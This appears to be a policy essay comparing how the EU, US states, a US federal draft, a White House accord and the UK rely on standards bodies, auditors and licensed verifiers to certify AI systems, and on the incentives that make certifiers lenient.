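The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. Harmonised standards supply the detail, and they acquire legal effect in steps:

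1. The European Commission drafts a standardisation request, and a committee of member states votes on it. CEN and CENELEC then decide whether to accept it. The AI request of May 2023 covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.
2. CEN and CENELEC write the standard and put it to their national members.
3. The Commission compares the finished text with its request and with the Act. It can cite the standard in the Official Journal, cite only part of it, or refuse.
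4. Once the citation takes effect, a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.
5. The provider assesses its own system or hires a notified body, depending on the type of system.
6. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete the citation step, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

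For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside review before selling it. Private experts may therefore write the detailed rules, and the provider alone may decide that it has met them. Authorities must then start by presuming that it has.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, face a stricter rule. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, to the Act's requirements for the system itself, such as data quality and accuracy. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. Applying EN 18286 isn't enough to allow self-assessment, because it covers the provider's quality management rather than the system itself. The standards that could allow it were still drafts in July 2026. When the Commission cites them, providers who apply them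 will have both a lighter burden of proof and no compulsory outside check, so a weak standard would do more damage here than elsewhere.

AI in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body. A national authority designates each notified body and must monitor it. The body may not design, sell, use or advise on the systems it assesses. Its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and it must suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem.

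The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with its breast implants. But a notified body that breaks the Act's rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. In the earlier example, if the authorities did impose such fines, adding $15 million to the cost of exposure would make leniency profitable only when the chance of exposure was below 1.5%, rather than 6%.

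Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives providers of standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than the original Act. Providers of high-risk AI within regulated products have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the obligations for standalone systems or delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

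### When can the Commission write the rules itself?

Under the Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. These specifications give providers the same presumption of conformity as the bodies' standards would. A provider that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

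The Commission also cannot adopt a common specification if it has already cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements, or expects to cite one within a reasonable time. This could make the power hard to use, and it makes being strict much easier before a standard is cited than afterwards. Suppose the Commission cites a standard for hiring software, and researchers then find that its bias test misses most discrimination. Before adopting a common specification, the Commission would have to withdraw the citation, and companies that relied on the standard would lose their presumption of conformity until a replacement was ready.

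Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe a dilemma for the Commission, which has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private bodies but finds AI rules too political to give up control. They find that it has robust ways to intervene in standard-setting, but that using them might damage the European system's integrity and legitimacy. That risk is real, since companies may send fewer engineers to committees that officials often overrule. However, citing a poor standard to keep the committees happy would also damage the system's legitimacy.

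### Who may read a harmonised standard for free?

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

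The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private bodies write them and companies don't have to follow them. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law expects of them. A parent, for example, might want to know whether a toy meets the safety rules. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards and annulled the Commission's refusal to do so.

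The ruling gives people a right to request documents from the Commission, but doesn't oblige anyone to put every standard on a public website. The Court also left open whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, so someone who obtains a copy may not be free to republish it. DIN still sells EN 18286, although the Court's reasoning should now apply to that standard because it has been cited.

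In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the European Commission over its decision to release European standards based on their texts. The dispute matters for AI because CEN and CENELEC adopt international texts where they can. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that this non-commercial posting was fair use.

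Free access to standards would help outsiders judge a certificate, but someone would have to replace the lost sales revenue. If large companies do so through higher membership fees, they may gain influence over the standards. Public money would avoid that problem, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal for free access will need a convincing funding plan.

### The American verification model

Several American proposals would have governments license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems. Fathom, a group that has promoted the idea for two years, sets out the basic version in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. After hearing from the public, a government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some risk. Licensed verifiers then write technical criteria for those outcomes and test the companies that volunteer. A company that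 passes earns a seal, and a state could also protect it from some lawsuits. The company loses the seal if its standards slip, and a verifier loses its licence if it is no longer independent.

The example of lenient scheme A and stricter scheme B suggests that competition won't produce the "race to the top" Fathom expects. Demanding buyers could refuse A's certificate because it meant less. But if the law gives companies the same protection from lawsuits whichever licensed verifier certifies them, a company that mainly wants the protection will choose A. The licensing authority's minimum may then become the usual level of strictness. Fathom now accepts part of this. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification.

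Legal protection also changes who pays when a verified system fails. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and injures ten people, who would otherwise have won $1 million each. If the seal blocks their claims, the victims bear the $10 million loss themselves. Under a weaker form of protection, the developer could use the seal as evidence that it took care, and the victims could present evidence that it didn't. Developers would still benefit from verification, but a court could find them liable if the verifier had made a mistake.

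The Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious than Fathom. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a developer's own staff would miss. But it points out that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers want, that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. In a companion article, the Center adds that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the ways AI is most likely to cause harm.

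These objections are serious for a scheme that attaches a legal benefit to passing. A licence shows that a verifier met the government's conditions, but a licensed verifier may still have no reliable test for deception. The government could limit the benefit to risks that have good tests and, for other risks, ask for published findings without a pass mark.

### What the states have passed

Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill's wording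 and testified for the Californian bills, so it is not a neutral source.

California passed two laws that work together. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verifiers. An early version would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. A register makes it possible to exclude bad auditors from the market, which voluntary accreditation can't do. But registration may become a misleading mark of quality if auditors can register before the state has decided what they must be able to do.

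Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license verifiers, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Fathom reports that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, in which the state sets the outcomes and independent experts check products against them. California has yet to settle its standards. So far, these laws mainly show that legislators are interested, although Fathom presents them as evidence that the model has become established. Unlike these three states, Illinois imposes a firm duty to undergo an audit.

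### A federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes a national version. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic member, released it in June as a discussion draft. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo verification. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

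The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, used methods that new technology had made obsolete, or approved models that turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

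A verifier would audit each large developer every six months, with access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell CAISI. CAISI could also order an extra audit to reproduce a result. This resembles the repeat readings that helped keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, although the draft doesn't expressly require a different verifier to do the extra audit. Developers would still choose their verifiers.

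The definition of safety is probably the weakest part. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The EU's AI Act leaves benefits out of its definition of risk. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 2% gets an expected loss of $20 billion and approves the safeguards. Another that puts it at 8% gets $80 billion and rejects them. Nobody can measure this probability precisely enough to say which is right, and a developer can look for a verifier that tends to make low estimates. The people who would suffer the disaster may also receive few of the benefits.

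The draft protects verifiers, rather than developers, from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The case for this is that few firms would audit frontier models if one mistake could lead to a billion-dollar claim. But immunity also reduces what a certifier can lose by being lenient. In the earlier example, exposure would cost the certifier $5 million. If $2 million of that were damages, removing them would make leniency pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 10%, up from 6%. A cap on damages would keep more of the deterrent while still making the work insurable.

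The draft would also exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. Some details, such as unfixed security flaws, have to stay secret. But a complete exemption would make it hard for outsiders to notice if a verifier approved nearly everyone, unless CAISI published the results itself.

The verification rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. With the first audit due within a year, developers might undergo only four or five audits. An expiry date gives Congress a reason to correct mistakes, but it can also encourage developers to wait for the rules to lapse. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so a federal act along these lines could displace the Illinois audits and then expire.

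### Who defines safety, who tests and who can block?

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals within days of the federal draft. Fathom offers a useful comparison of all three, though it judges them against its own model.

| Arrangement | Who sets the safety outcome | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act in general terms; standards bodies in detail, subject to the Commission | The provider or a notified body | A notified body by refusing a compulsory certificate; public authorities after sale |
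| Federal draft | CAISI, using the draft's definition | A licensed verifier that the developer retains | Possibly a court, at the request of an attorney general |
| Anthropic's proposal | CAISI | Qualified independent evaluators | The government could block or deter it |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI would set only the audit method | An auditor that the developer retains | The government could only advise |
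| Fathom's model for voluntary schemes | The government, after public feedback | A licensed verifier | Nobody, though the product would lack the seal |

Fathom is right to prefer outcome standards, which set how safe a model must be, to OpenAI's idea of standardising only the audit. If CAISI fixed the number of attacks an auditor must try but not how many may succeed, two developers could pass excellent audits with models that differ greatly in safety. Fathom also criticises OpenAI for letting developers hire their own auditors. The federal draft also allows this, but only from a list of licensed auditors.

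Fathom overstates how clearly the draft would let officials stop a dangerous release. The verification section sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, report or keep records, but lists none for releasing a model whose safeguards the verifier found inadequate. After an audit, the developer must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any". An attorney general could ask a court to enforce the section, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a violation would have to refer it within seven days. But a developer could argue that it had obeyed the law by hiring a verifier and filing its reports. An explicit ban on releasing a model without a favourable report would rule out that argument.

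### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has archived the two-page text, which has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four commitments for each company are, in summary:

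- to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways;
- to have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the controls;
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

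*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

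The accord initially had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire an external auditor, form their internal teams and announce timetables for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

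The order of these dates is odd, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use. The wording of the audit commitment is a bigger problem. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. If the company intends its filter to block half of all requests for help with malware, and it does, the auditor can report that the control works. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation.

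Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a different criticism, that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and outside review of the auditors' work. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the definitions are indeed missing from the accord's text.

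Desai writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses, then praises the joint AICPA and AIUC offering as a promising step. AIUC's work raises a similar concern because, by Schellman's own account, it helps clients fix gaps in their safeguards before testing those safeguards.

The accord could still help. A board committee that receives an auditor's warning in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance later, and a customer or insurer could ask to see the report. A company could make its promise more convincing by publishing the auditor's name, fee, scope and deadline when it announces the appointment.

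### Britain starts with the assessors

The British government has concentrated on building a market for assessment. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and valued their output at £1.01 billion. It said that output could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market.

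The department considered three ways to control quality: certifying or registering the professionals who do the work, certifying their methods, or relying on accreditation of the firms. It favoured starting with the professionals because methods for assessing AI change quickly, and accreditation works best when there is a settled standard to check a firm against. A code of ethics and a list of necessary skills can remain useful when the tests change. The department planned to bring professional and standards bodies together to develop both, to work on assessors' access to information, and to set up an £11 million innovation fund.

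This is a sensible order for a young field, but qualified people can still work for a firm that depends on its clients. The Gujarat regulator recertified audit teams every two years, but the auditors still reported false readings. Professional registration reduces leniency only if the professional body investigates complaints and removes people from the register.

Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the main follow-up in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for information technology, to build trust in AI and support economic growth. The Labour government that published the roadmap has since left office. Under its approach, a ministry that wanted assurance to become a large industry might hesitate to impose rules that would drive firms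 out of it.

### Would officials use their powers?

A public authority can correct private standards and certifiers in three main ways. It can reject a bad standard, suspend a bad certifier, or inspect the product itself. Each power has a drawback that may discourage officials from using it.

The Commission has shown that it will reject a standard by refusing to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, but it did so early in the process, when a refusal did companies little harm. If an important standard arrives shortly before December 2027 with a serious flaw, the Commission will have to cite it, cite only the sound parts, or leave thousands of providers without a standard. Parliament and the member states can also object after citation and ask the Commission to withdraw the citation.

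Stricter oversight of certifiers can leave too few of them to do the work, as happened with medical devices in the EU. After the PIP breast implant scandal, European officials began joint inspections of notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, and over the next few years their number fell from around 80 to fewer than 60. A 2017 regulation then required the rest to reapply under stricter rules. By early 2023 fewer than 40 had qualified, too few to renew all the certificates on time. To prevent device shortages, the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The stricter rules were justified, but they left so few certifiers that the authorities could hardly suspend another.

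The shortage could be worse in AI, where a suspended verifier might be the only one able to test for a particular danger. Under the federal draft, CAISI would have to revoke a licence in certain circumstances even if nobody could take over the work. Officials might therefore avoid making the finding that triggers revocation. They would find it easier to use a power to suspend a verifier for one type of test while a public agency does that test.

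Direct inspection depends least on private firms and most on the skill of officials. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand a provider's documentation and training data. They can also ask for source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. They can act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, so following a harmonised standard doesn't fully protect a provider from enforcement. For general-purpose models, the Commission can carry out evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But many member states missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, which suggests they didn't have large teams of inspectors ready.

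An agency can also lose the ability to inspect by delegating too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international review found that the agency had known too little about the aircraft's flight-control software to assess it independently. The agency could legally have taken back the work at any time, but its staff didn't know enough to recognize that this was necessary.

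Secrecy makes such a weakness harder to notice. In June 2026 the White House ordered a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, and kept it confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a test for biological weapons, but much less reason to hide which risks they test for, how many people do the work, and what happens when a model fails.

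Agencies could keep their skills by repeating a few randomly chosen private assessments every year and publishing how often they disagreed with the certifier. Even if they repeated a smaller share than the fifth that engineers re-checked in Gujarat, officials would get regular practice with current systems and would be able to identify a lenient certifier before an accident happened.
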